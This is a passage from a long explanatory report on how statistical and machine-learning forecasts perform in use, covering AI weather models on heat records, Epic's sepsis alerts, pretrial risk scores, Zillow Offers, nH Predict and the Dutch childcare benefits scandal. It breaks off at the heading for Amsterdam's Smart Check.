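For a given correlation, this is lowest when σ = ρ. The less predictable the weather is, the less the forecasts should vary.

Suppose a town's midday temperature is normally distributed with an average of 25°C and a standard deviation of 5°C. Forecast A has the same average and standard deviation, and a correlation of 0.8 with the actual temperature. Forecast B is forecast A with every value moved a fifth of the way towards 25°C.

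| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error, all days | 3.2°C | 3.0°C |
| Root-mean-square error, days that reach 40°C | 4.5°C | 6.4°C |
| How often it forecasts 40°C or more | 1 day in 740 | 1 day in 11,300 |

B scores better than the other forecast across all days but much worse on the hottest ones, though anyone who knows the formula can convert one forecast into the other. Days of 40°C or more occur about once in 740 days, so a pipeline that uses B with a 40°C trigger will hardly ever act.

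### Misses against false alarms

Testing only on days when a record occurred has another drawback, which statisticians call the *forecaster's dilemma*. A model that predicts extreme heat every day will do well on such a test, because the test ignores its false alarms. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, measured both kinds of mistake on records in 2022. Zhang, who led the earlier study, is one of the authors. For every 1,000 heat records that occurred, their published rates imply these numbers:

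| Model | Records forecast | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 531 | 469 | 990 |
| GraphCast | 301 | 699 | 298 |
| Aurora | 268 | 732 | 112 |
| Pangu-Weather | 184 | 816 | 182 |

HRES caught the most records but raised almost two false alarms for each one it caught. An organisation that acts only when the forecast breaks the record should prefer HRES to Aurora if a miss does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. A miss probably does that much harm for many public warnings, but it might not when the decision is whether to shut down a factory.

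The choice of score can reverse the ranking in the same way. When Biegert and colleagues scored only the days with records, HRES generally came first. But it came last at longer lead times on a score that counts a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss. They conclude that the models' forecasts contained roughly the same information about extremes, except Pangu-Weather's, which contained somewhat less, and that most of the differences came from poor calibration.

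Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by shifting each model's forecasts up or down, which lets forecasts that understate extremes cross the record more often. They found that HRES still had fewer false alarms than GraphCast when both caught the same share of records, which suggests that its forecasts contained more information about records.

The earlier paper by Biegert and colleagues suggests the opposite. The researchers converted each forecast into probabilities based on what happened after similar forecasts at the same place. GraphCast then did better than HRES on monthly records for every variable and lead time. However, they fitted this conversion to the same year of data they used for scoring, so no forecaster could have had it in advance. In a separate check on Pangu-Weather and HRES, they fitted it to two earlier years. The ranking mostly held for moderately rare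 events, but both models generally fell further short of their potential as events became rarer.

Muting therefore explains much of the AI models' poor showing on records, but it remains unsettled whether their forecasts contain less information about them.

### Ensembles reverse the result

An *ensemble* is a set of forecasts for the same time, each describing a different possible future. ECMWF makes one by running its physics-based model 50 times, with small differences between runs. Some newer AI models also produce ensembles, and their developers train them to match the whole distribution of outcomes. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have similar trouble with record-breaking events, because the models learn from the same past weather.

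Wessel, Spuler and colleagues tested that expectation in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026), using forecasts of heat over land in 2022 made up to five days ahead. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the ECMWF ensemble. The share was 9% to 17% for Google's WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen, another AI ensemble. The AI ensembles' average forecasts were off by 1.4 to 2.9°C on records, compared with 2.8 to 4.1°C for the ECMWF average.

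The first comparison is weaker evidence about warnings than it seems. Suppose the old record is 38°C, the hottest forecast in an ensemble is 39°C, and the temperature reaches 40°C. Every forecast was too low, but a system that warns of broken records could still have issued a warning. WeatherNext 2's ensemble also has 64 forecasts, compared with 50 in ECMWF's, so it is somewhat more likely to include an extreme one.

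The stated probabilities are better evidence on warnings. Heat records happened 48% more often than the ECMWF ensemble's three-day forecasts implied. They happened 3% less often than WeatherNext 2's forecasts implied, which is close to perfect calibration. Wessel and colleagues also used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 for none), which penalises both misses and false alarms. WeatherNext 2's score on records was 24% better than ECMWF's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better.

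Wessel and colleagues removed some of that advantage fairly easily by adjusting the average and spread of the physics-based ensemble, using its errors from 2018 and 2019. After that, only 9% to 16% of records exceeded all of the ensemble's forecasts, about the same as for WeatherNext 2. The corrected ensemble overestimated the chance of records, which occurred only 72% as often as its probabilities implied, but the correction still improved the Brier score by 14%. A weather service that already makes such corrections would gain less from switching to AI than the comparison with the uncorrected ensemble suggests.

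An ensemble helps an automated pipeline only if it covers enough of the possible outcomes. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than every forecast in the ECMWF ensemble, both 36 and 12 hours ahead. A system using that ensemble would have put the chance of such heat at zero. The AI ensembles, however, gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed temperature.

### How far the later result reaches

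These results depend heavily on which weather data the forecasts are judged against. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's own estimate of conditions at the start of each forecast. That dataset contains 795,818 heat records for 2022, while ERA5 contains 622,799, and only 317,268 appear in both. When judged against ERA5, the AI ensembles lost most of their advantage on records, and their Brier scores three days ahead were worse than ECMWF's.

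The AI models again did better than ECMWF when checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but by a smaller margin. Of the records at these stations, 50% to 52% were above every AI forecast, while 62% to 63% were above every ECMWF forecast. WeatherNext 2's advantage in Brier score was 10% three days ahead and 19% three and a half days ahead. I would give these figures more weight than the headline ones because they come from thermometers.

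The study covers one year and one variable. Temperature changes smoothly across space and time, which gives large samples. Wessel and colleagues leave open whether AI models can forecast unprecedented cyclones or rainfall. ECMWF has also increased its ensemble's resolution since 2022. In a later paper with Biegert, Zhang accepts that rankings depend on the score, but they tested no ensembles, so the paper does not address this result. Evidence on other extremes is mixed. In a conference talk, Zhang and colleagues noted that AI models forecast cyclone paths better than HRES does, but cyclone intensity worse than physics-based forecasts do. The AI models forecast the 2021 North American winter storm well, but did worse than HRES on that year's Pacific Northwest heatwave.

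The success of AI ensembles is also consistent with the cyclone experiment. Records in the later studies are local, so a temperature that breaks London's July record may be ordinary in Madrid, and a model can learn from Madrid's data. Sun and colleagues, however, removed strong tropical cyclones anywhere in the world from the training data, which left the model nothing similar to learn from.

### Outside weather forecasting

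The averaging effect is a mathematical result, so it applies to any model trained on squared error. A hospital model might forecast an average stay of six days both for a patient who will almost certainly stay six days and for one who will probably leave after three but has a one-in-nine chance of staying thirty. A rule that reserves long-term beds based on the average will treat both patients the same. The hospital needs the probability of a long stay, and has to check that this probability is accurate for the patients most likely to stay long.

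The good results on heat records are harder to apply to lending. The same physical laws govern the atmosphere everywhere, so a model can use data from a heatwave in one country to forecast one in another. A lender can rely less on data from another country's recession, because bankruptcy law, unemployment benefits and borrowers' habits differ. The AI ensembles' success also depends partly on physics, because they start each forecast from ECMWF's physics-based estimate of current conditions, and lenders have no equivalent starting point.

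Weather services can also find their mistakes sooner than lenders can. Wessel and colleagues corrected the physics-based ensemble using two years of past forecasts, for which every outcome was known. Two years of twelve-month loans might include no recession. The lender also has no physics-based model to compare against, so it is less likely to notice that its own model's forecasts don't reach the worst outcomes.

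A lender with records from a past recession could copy the cyclone experiment by training its model without those years, then testing whether it forecasts the rise in defaults. Training one version of FourCastNet took about a week on four specialised processors, but many models for structured data can be trained in minutes. If the model failed the test, the lender would have good reason not to let it approve loans without human review during a recession, though passing would not prove that it could handle the next one.

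## Studies of forecasting systems in use

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, offers hospitals a model that forecasts which patients will develop sepsis. The model updates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes and automatically alerts staff when a score is above the hospital's threshold. A doctor or nurse then decides what to do. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) calls the model perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care.

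### The first sepsis model

Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63.

Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model missed 1,709 of these cases, giving it a sensitivity of 33%. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, and about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Doctors had often already noticed the sepsis. Only 183 of the flagged sepsis patients had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

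Much of the gap between the two AUCs comes from how each side defined sepsis. In Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by picking up signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the US government's and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that mattered less to hospitals and patients.

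A later evaluation by Kamran and colleagues supports Singh's concern. Dutta and colleagues report that the first model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when the evaluation counted only scores from before treatment began.

Other sites have also had poor results like Michigan's. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined outside studies of several Epic models in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*.

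| What the model forecasts | AUC reported by Epic | Combined AUC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration model did about as well as Epic had reported, so a developer's figures can be accurate elsewhere. Some of the other gaps may look larger than they are, because the outside studies covered very different patients. For end-of-life care, the largest study followed 215,731 older adults and found an AUC of 0.82. Two small studies of cancer patients, with AUCs of 0.71 and 0.73, lowered the average to 0.76.

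The sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across 11 sites. It was 0.54 and 0.56 at two hospitals where 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at one where 4% did. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, similarly reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The early warnings appear to be least reliable in hospitals with unusually sick patients, which have the most to gain from them.

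### The second version

According to Wang and colleagues, Epic stopped selling its one-size-fits-all model after the Michigan study and a series of news reports. By then it had developed a second version, which each hospital can tune using data from its own past patients. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations, with a total of 731 hospitals, were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

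*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version at four US health systems just after each had started using it. Each health system had tuned the model to its own records. The study covered 227,091 patient encounters, and the researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the test.

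| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version outperformed the first at every site. On the same patients, the first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. But the right threshold varied widely between sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

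Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour and had no blood count yet. Counting those patients as missed lowers the model's sensitivity from 60% to 42% in Michigan and to 54% at Emory (last row of the table).

The study defined sepsis partly by whether doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, which makes the alert more likely to be counted as correct. This is a form of performative prediction. Recorded sepsis rates didn't change after the new model came into use, which suggests that the effect was small, but the first model was already sending alerts and may have affected the earlier rates too.

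Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the second version at nine hospitals in the northeastern US without showing clinicians the scores. Over 198,494 encounters, its AUC was 0.89 on the definition of sepsis it was trained on. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases and false alarms, it flagged 21% of encounters and caught 82% of sepsis cases, but only about one in nine flagged patients had sepsis.

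That AUC partly reflects easy comparisons. In 68% of encounters, the patient went home from the emergency department, and very few of these patients had sepsis. Patients admitted from the emergency department are harder to tell apart, and among them the AUC was 0.75.

### One patient, hundreds of forecasts

A model that scores a patient every 15 minutes makes 96 forecasts a day, and researchers disagree about how to evaluate them. Most studies evaluate the forecasts once per patient, using the patient's highest score. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) compared this method with repeatedly checking whether the latest scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. They ran the second version of a sepsis model at three Boston-area hospitals, without tuning it locally or showing clinicians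 its scores.

The model had an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for each true one when it was graded by patient, but an AUC of 0.62 and about 24 false alerts for each true one when it was graded by forecast. The second result is closer to what a nurse on the ward experiences, because the same patient can set off the alarm many times.

Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this and calculated that an eight-hour mute would greatly reduce the number of alerts. In the Boston data, however, the same mute lowered the AUC to 0.53, barely better than chance. Tuttle and colleagues think early false alarms triggered the mute, which silenced later alerts, including those shortly before sepsis began.

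The AUC of 0.62 may understate the model's performance at a hospital that has tuned it. When Dutta and colleagues evaluated each forecast from their locally trained version separately, the AUC was 0.84 for sepsis in the next eight hours. The two studies also handled time differently. Tuttle and colleagues averaged separate AUCs for each hour after admission, which excludes any accuracy the model gains from predicting that sepsis is most common soon after patients arrive.

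### Whether alerts save lives

None of these studies measured whether the second version improved patients' outcomes. Across Epic's sepsis models, Dutta and colleagues found only one study that suggested a benefit, in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts. But that study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who look harder for sepsis will find more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if nobody's treatment improves.

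The evidence for rival systems is somewhat better. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a study of one system in which mortality was 18.7% lower when staff confirmed alerts within three hours. The review rates the study at serious risk of bias, because staff probably respond faster to patients who are obviously ill and on shifts with enough nurses. A before-and-after study of another system found a 17% reduction in mortality after adjusting for season, patient mix and long-term trends. Neither study assigned patients at random.

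An alert also has no effect if staff ignore it. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. It attributes this to workload, alert fatigue and the model's errors.

### A pretrial score where violence is rarer

The Public Safety Assessment gives American judges an advisory rating of how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again before trial, with a separate flag for violence. The advocacy group Coalition to End Money Bond (2026) reports that Cook County, which includes Chicago, still uses it. Violent reoffending there seems to be much rarer than in the data used to develop the tool.

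According to The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray*, 7% of people with the highest violence score in the developer's data were rearrested for a violent crime before trial. In Cook County, the share was below 1% among those released between October 2017 and December 2018. The score for any new offence was also too high. In the developer's data, 55% of people with the highest score were rearrested, but prosecutors in Cook County charged only 24% of them with a new offence.

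This can happen even if the tool ranks defendants correctly. It scores people on facts such as their record, so someone with a given record gets the same flag in a violent city and a peaceful one, although the risk can be very different. Under Elkan's correction for a changed base rate, a risk of 7% falls to roughly 0.75% if violent reoffending becomes a tenth as common. The unchanged threshold then separates people at very low risk from people at even lower risk.

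Based on the developer's figures, a judge who detained everyone with the violence flag would detain about 14 people for each violent rearrest she prevented, but based on Cook County's figures, the number would be more than 100. A court can reduce the problem by calculating the local rearrest rate for each score and giving judges that number instead of the words "high risk".

The size of the error in Cook County is uncertain. A MacArthur Foundation summary, citing research at Loyola University Chicago, reports that 3% of all released defendants had a new violent case. If this figure and the one for defendants with the violence flag measured the same thing, the flagged defendants would have been less violent than average, which is hard to believe. The two sources probably used different definitions or periods.

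The rearrest rate may also mislead because it covers only defendants who were released, a problem known as selective labels. Criminal Legal News reports that judges released fewer than half of the defendants whom the tool rated high risk. If judges tended to detain the most dangerous of them, the low rearrest rate among the others understates the risk of the whole group. But judges in the places that supplied the original data also detained some people, so this would explain the low rate only if Cook County's judges were much more selective.

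### Slow decay and sudden shocks

A model that works when first deployed may not work three years later. In *On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments*, Jourdan, Sen and colleagues (2021) tested this using 36 months of data from an industrial test rig. The task was to identify which of six gases was present from the readings of 16 sensors. They trained several common types of model on half the records from the first ten months, then tested them on the other half and on the following 26 months.

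All the models did well on the held-out records from the first ten months, and all became much less accurate over time. The six gases stayed the same, but the sensors aged and conditions around the rig changed. Calibration also deteriorated, as most models' confidence did not fall in proportion to their accuracy. A factory that sent only low-confidence cases to an inspector would therefore have missed many of the new errors. Random forests, which average many decision trees, kept their calibration best.

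Results from a test rig may not hold in a factory, and decay isn't inevitable over shorter periods. Dutta and colleagues looked for decay in the sepsis model week by week over five and a half months and found none. This is reassuring for that period, but it is little evidence of how the model will perform when the hospital changes its laboratory equipment or its rules for prescribing antibiotics.

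Other changes happen almost overnight. When governments imposed lockdowns in the spring of 2020, offices and factories closed within days, and electricity demand dropped sharply in many countries. Models that relied on the calendar and the weather had learned how much power people use on an ordinary cool Tuesday in March, and that pattern no longer held.

Electricity companies have a great advantage over lenders in such a crisis because they learn actual demand almost immediately. In an invented example, demand falls by 15% overnight and stays at that level, and a company corrects its forecast each day by a fifth of the latest error. The error shrinks to about 3% of normal demand after a week and 0.7% after two. If the company instead retrains once a month on three years of records, weighting each day equally, the first month of lockdown makes up less than 3% of the data and hardly changes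 the forecast.

A company that corrects its forecasts this quickly will also react to a single unusual day, and its forecasts will be too low after the lockdown ends until they catch up.

### Better predictions or more places

To try to raise graduation rates and reduce racial inequality, Wisconsin launched a system in 2012 that predicts which pupils are at risk of dropping out. Such a system can rank pupils accurately without helping many of them graduate, because teachers may already know who is struggling or the school may have no tutor to offer.

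Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, cite Wisconsin's system as an example of the choice between improving predictions and paying for something else. They model an agency that wants to find the worst-off people in a population but can assess only part of that population. The agency assesses the people with the worst predicted outcomes. The model assumes that outcomes and forecast errors follow normal distributions.

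Suppose the agency wants to find the worst-off 20% of the population, can assess 20% of the population, and has forecasts with an R-squared of 0.25. Their formula implies that it would find about 44% of the worst-off group. Raising R-squared to 0.45, a large improvement for a forecast about people's lives, would increase this to 54%. Doubling the number of assessments instead would increase it to 69%.

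The agency should therefore choose more assessments over better forecasts unless the assessments cost more than about 2.4 times as much. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues found a similar pattern in records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers, where the goal was to identify people at risk of long-term unemployment. Improving the forecasts was most valuable when they were either almost useless or almost perfect.

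These results assume that assessing someone who turns out not to need help does no harm. That is plausible for an offer of tutoring, but not for a child-protection investigation. The formula also measures how many people an agency finds, not how many it helps. If tutoring doesn't keep pupils in school, neither better predictions nor more tutoring places will raise the graduation rate.

### Automated insulin delivery

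People with type 1 diabetes need to take insulin, and the right dose changes from hour to hour. Too little lets blood glucose rise, and too much can cause unconsciousness. In an automated insulin delivery system, a sensor under the skin typically measures glucose every five minutes. Software forecasts future glucose levels and adjusts an insulin pump without needing the wearer's approval.

Automated insulin delivery systems give individual doses without human review, and mistakes can kill. Yet randomised trials have found that people who use these systems spend more of the day with their glucose in the target range, usually 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre, than people who use a sensor and adjust their own pumps.

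The forecast only has to be right for a short time. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one unit of insulin lowers a wearer's glucose by 50 milligrams per decilitre, and the software gives 0.1 units too much every five minutes. After half an hour the excess is 0.6 units, which will eventually lower glucose by 30 milligrams per decilitre. That is unpleasant but seldom dangerous. By then the sensor has supplied six new readings, and although the pump can't take insulin back, it can withhold the next doses.

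Designers also limit how much insulin the software can deliver in a given time, and the software reduces or stops delivery when it forecasts that glucose will fall too low. If the software loses the sensor's signal, the pump returns to a preset rate, roughly the treatment the wearer would have had without the forecast.

Most automated insulin systems still ask the wearer to enter meals, because a meal does not show up in earlier glucose readings. By the time the sensor detects it, insulin given under the skin acts too slowly to prevent a peak. Some failures are unrelated to forecasting. If the tube that carries the insulin comes loose, glucose rises and the wearer can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

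### Feedback, size and stability

Insulin delivery differs from lending and pretrial release in ways that matter more than the quality of the model.

| System | When the outcome is known | What one wrong action can do | How stable the process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin delivery | Within minutes or hours | Raise or lower glucose, which later doses can partly correct | Varies daily, but within familiar limits |
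| A shop's milk orders | Within a day or two | Waste some milk or leave a shelf empty | Mostly repeats by week and season |
| Sepsis alerts | Within hours or days | Waste a nurse's time, or leave a patient untreated | Differs between hospitals |
| Pretrial flags | After months, and only for people released | Keep someone in jail, or release someone who attacks a person | Differs between places |
| Loan approvals | After a year, and only for loans made | Lose $5,700 at the invented lender | Changes with the economy |

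Quick feedback is most useful when each action is small. A shop that orders ten crates too many on Monday can order ten fewer on Tuesday, so it loses little by letting a mediocre model place its orders. If a court learns after six months that it detained the wrong person, it can't undo the detention.

Card payments fall in between. If a bank blocks a genuine purchase, the customer can confirm it by text message within a minute, so the bank quickly learns about many of its false alarms. But it may not learn about a fraud it let through until the customer reads a statement weeks later.

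The sepsis model gets feedback faster than any lender does, but the feedback is harder to interpret. Doctors and engineers broadly agree on the number a glucose sensor produces, whereas sepsis has more than one standard definition. Dutta and colleagues applied three of them to the same 198,494 encounters and found 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases. How often a hospital's alerts are right therefore depends heavily on which definition it chooses.

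## Case reports and reviews of failures

Lawsuits, company accounts and public inquiries describe some failures in far more detail than a statistical study can, and four cases are especially well documented. Zillow, a US property website, based the prices it paid for houses partly on forecasts of their resale prices. UnitedHealth, a large US health insurer, uses a model called nH Predict to estimate how long patients will need nursing care. The Dutch tax office scored childcare benefit claims by how likely they were to be wrong, and the city of Amsterdam tested a similar model, Smart Check, on welfare applications.

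| | Zillow Offers | nH Predict | Dutch childcare benefits | Smart Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the model estimated | A house's resale price | Days of nursing care needed | Risk that a claim was wrong | Risk that an application was wrong |
| What followed | An offer to the owner | Disputed: advice to staff, or an end to coverage | A check by an official | A check by an investigator |
| Who could intervene | Pricing analysts and managers | Care coordinators and physicians | Officials, who saw no reason for the score | Investigators and the city government |
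| How the trouble surfaced | Houses were worth less than Zillow had paid | Patients' families and reporters | Parents, journalists and members of parliament | A planned pilot |
| How long it took | Under five months | Over four years | Several years | The length of the pilot |
| Known cost | $881.5 million loss in 2021 | Not established | Tens of thousands of families in debt or hardship | Building and testing the model |

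### Zillow Offers

Zillow started buying houses in 2018, planning to make light repairs and resell them quickly. Chief executive Rich Barton said in the *Z Q3 2021 Earnings Call* (2021) that the business depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead, and that the company had tested its forecasting on historical data and in simulations. Zillow aimed to keep its average result per house within 2% of breaking even. It made 5.76% in the second quarter of 2021 and expected to lose 5% to 7% in the fourth. Barton said forecasts had missed in both directions by much more than the company had modeled as possible.

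This happened while US house prices were rising, by nearly 20% in the year to August 2021 according to Carlson's *What the rest of us can learn from Zillow's real estate stumbles* (2021). Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). When it announced the closure of its house-buying division on 2 November, Zillow (2021) wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million, or about $31,000 for each one bought that quarter. Zillow's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2021, puts the year's write-down at $407.9 million and the division's pre-tax loss at $881.5 million. The company also planned to cut about a quarter of its staff.

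The model had little room for error. The annual report gives the median error of Zillow's public valuation tool, the Zestimate, as 2.65% for houses already listed for sale and 7.26% for others. On a house worth $388,000, about the average price at which Zillow resold that year, a 7.26% error is about $28,000, while the 2% target was less than $8,000. Zillow had more information about the houses it bought than the Zestimate used, and errors partly cancel across thousands of purchases, unless owners mostly accept the offers that are too high (selection on error) or the whole market moves.

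Zillow's management also changed how it used the forecasts. At first, a pricing expert adjusted each estimate before Zillow made an offer. In February 2021, the company began making initial offers in some markets without that step. Investors who later sued allege that Zillow then fell behind its purchasing targets, concluded that its models were underestimating the rise in prices, and began "Project Ketchup" to catch up with competitors. They also allege that between about June and August 2021, Zillow raised its offers by an average of 4% to 8% above the prices indicated by its algorithm and analysts (*Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc*, U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2022). A later order in the same case (2024) describes increases of up to 7%.

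Nobody has proved the investors' claims. The judge in 2022 had to accept their factual claims as true when deciding whether the case could continue, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* lists a trial date in September 2027. If the claims are right, the increases could account for between a third and two-thirds of the swing of nearly 12 percentage points between the second and fourth quarters. Even that share isn't purely management's error, because the increases were partly a response to forecasts that had been too low. Zillow's managers seem to have corrected for an underestimate just as the market was slowing.

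Redfin, a competitor facing the same market, made the opposite choice and began lowering its offers in March 2021. By June it assumed that houses would lose value before it could resell them. According to its chief executive, quoted by RealTrends (2021), the houses it sold in the third quarter fetched an average of 101.1% of their forecast price. This suggests that a cautious buyer could have avoided much of Zillow's loss. However, the figures are Redfin's own, and Redfin closed its house-buying business a year later.

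Growth also made forecasting harder. According to the lawsuit, Zillow tried to save money on renovations, contractors began turning down jobs, and a backlog of unsold houses built up. The longer a house waited for repairs, the further ahead Zillow had to forecast its price. On 18 October, Zillow stopped signing new contracts, citing its limited capacity to renovate, but it had already agreed to buy many more houses. It expected a further loss of $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly from these purchases.

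People could intervene at every stage of this pipeline, and if the investors are right, those interventions made the losses worse. The case is therefore weak evidence that algorithms can't price houses, but better evidence that people trying to meet a purchasing target can override the caution in a forecast.

### nH Predict

UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, privately run versions of the US public health insurance for older people. In July 2019 it began using nH Predict, through a subsidiary then called naviHealth, to estimate how long members leaving hospital for a skilled nursing facility would need to stay there. The families of two deceased members sued in November 2023. According to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, they allege that the tool overrode physicians' decisions.

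UnitedHealth denies this. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, the division that includes naviHealth, describes the tool as a guide to the care a patient may need. The company says physicians decide when to refuse coverage, using Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

Internal targets could make such a guide binding. The health news outlet STAT reported that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the projected length, and later within 1%. STAT took the 1% figure from internal documents, and InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* repeats it. For a projected stay of 17 days, 3% is about twelve hours and 1% is about four. An employee who had to meet the target for every patient would have almost no discretion. If the target applied to the average across an employee's patients,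 she could extend one patient's stay only by shortening another's. Even if a physician signed every refusal, the physician might see only the cases that the projection had flagged.

Such a target would also make the model look accurate. If staff end each patient's stay near the projected date, the recorded lengths of stay will match the projections even when patients needed more care. This would be performative prediction in which employees are instructed to make the forecast come true.

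The court record so far concerns who made the decisions. Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law displaced several of the families' claims, but he let them argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts and its duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims, so the question is whether they did. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company on 9 March 2026 to hand over documents on how the tool works, what it was designed to achieve and how the company's AI review board oversaw it. The order also covers the pay and performance reviews of the staff who recommended care.

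The company doesn't have to hand over the tool's data, rules or source code. The trial may therefore show who decided but not how accurate the projections were.

No court has yet decided whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to determine coverage. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the families have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected members, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, shows the two sides still arguing over a claim that members overpaid for their insurance.

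Accounts of the case, including the March order, often cite a US Senate investigation's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims (those for care after a hospital stay) more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This is weaker evidence against nH Predict than it looks. Post-acute care also includes rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where naviHealth has stated under oath that it doesn't use the tool. UnitedHealth may also have changed other policies in those years.

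The families' complaint alleged that patients win more than 90% of appeals, though only about 0.2% of members appeal. At those rates, 10,000 refusals would lead to about 20 appeals, at least 18 of them successful. The patients who appeal probably have unusually strong cases, so their success rate doesn't reliably show how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

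Wang and colleagues write that an algorithm introduced in 2013 led to false fraud accusations against 30,000 parents in the Netherlands, leaving some with debts of hundreds of thousands of euros. The official inquiries attribute much more of the harm to the law and the tax office's practices.

The Dutch tax office's model selected claims for an official to check. One of its inputs was whether the claimant had Dutch nationality, and in 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax office's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory. Officials who received high-scoring claims were not told what had raised the scores, so they could not easily tell when the model had selected someone for a bad reason.

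The size of the debt depended on how the tax office and the courts read the law. Childcare benefit covered part of the cost, and parents had to pay the rest. A parent who couldn't prove she had paid her full share could lose the whole year's benefit. In a hypothetical case, a mother receives €12,000 but can't document €300 of her share. Under a proportionate rule, she might have to repay a few hundred euros, but the tax office would demand the full €12,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. Officials also classified many parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which usually prevented them from repaying in affordable instalments.

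Some victims came to the tax office's attention without a risk score. Its anti-fraud team also investigated whole childcare agencies. When an agency was under suspicion, officials stopped payments to parents who used it, without first establishing that each parent had done anything wrong. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts, and the government resigned the following month.

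The model influenced which parents officials checked, while the law largely determined what happened to those who had made a mistake. If the tax office had picked claims at random, the same all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined families, though different ones. A more accurate model might have led to more ruined families, because it would have found more parents with small errors in their paperwork. Under a proportionate rule, a discriminatory model would still have harmed foreign parents by subjecting them to more checks, but it would have pushed far fewer of them into debt. Attributing all 30,000 wrongful accusations to the algorithm is therefore misleading. Wang and colleagues make a stronger point when they use the case to show what happens if people can't effectively challenge a decision based on incorrect data.

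### Amsterdam's Smart Check

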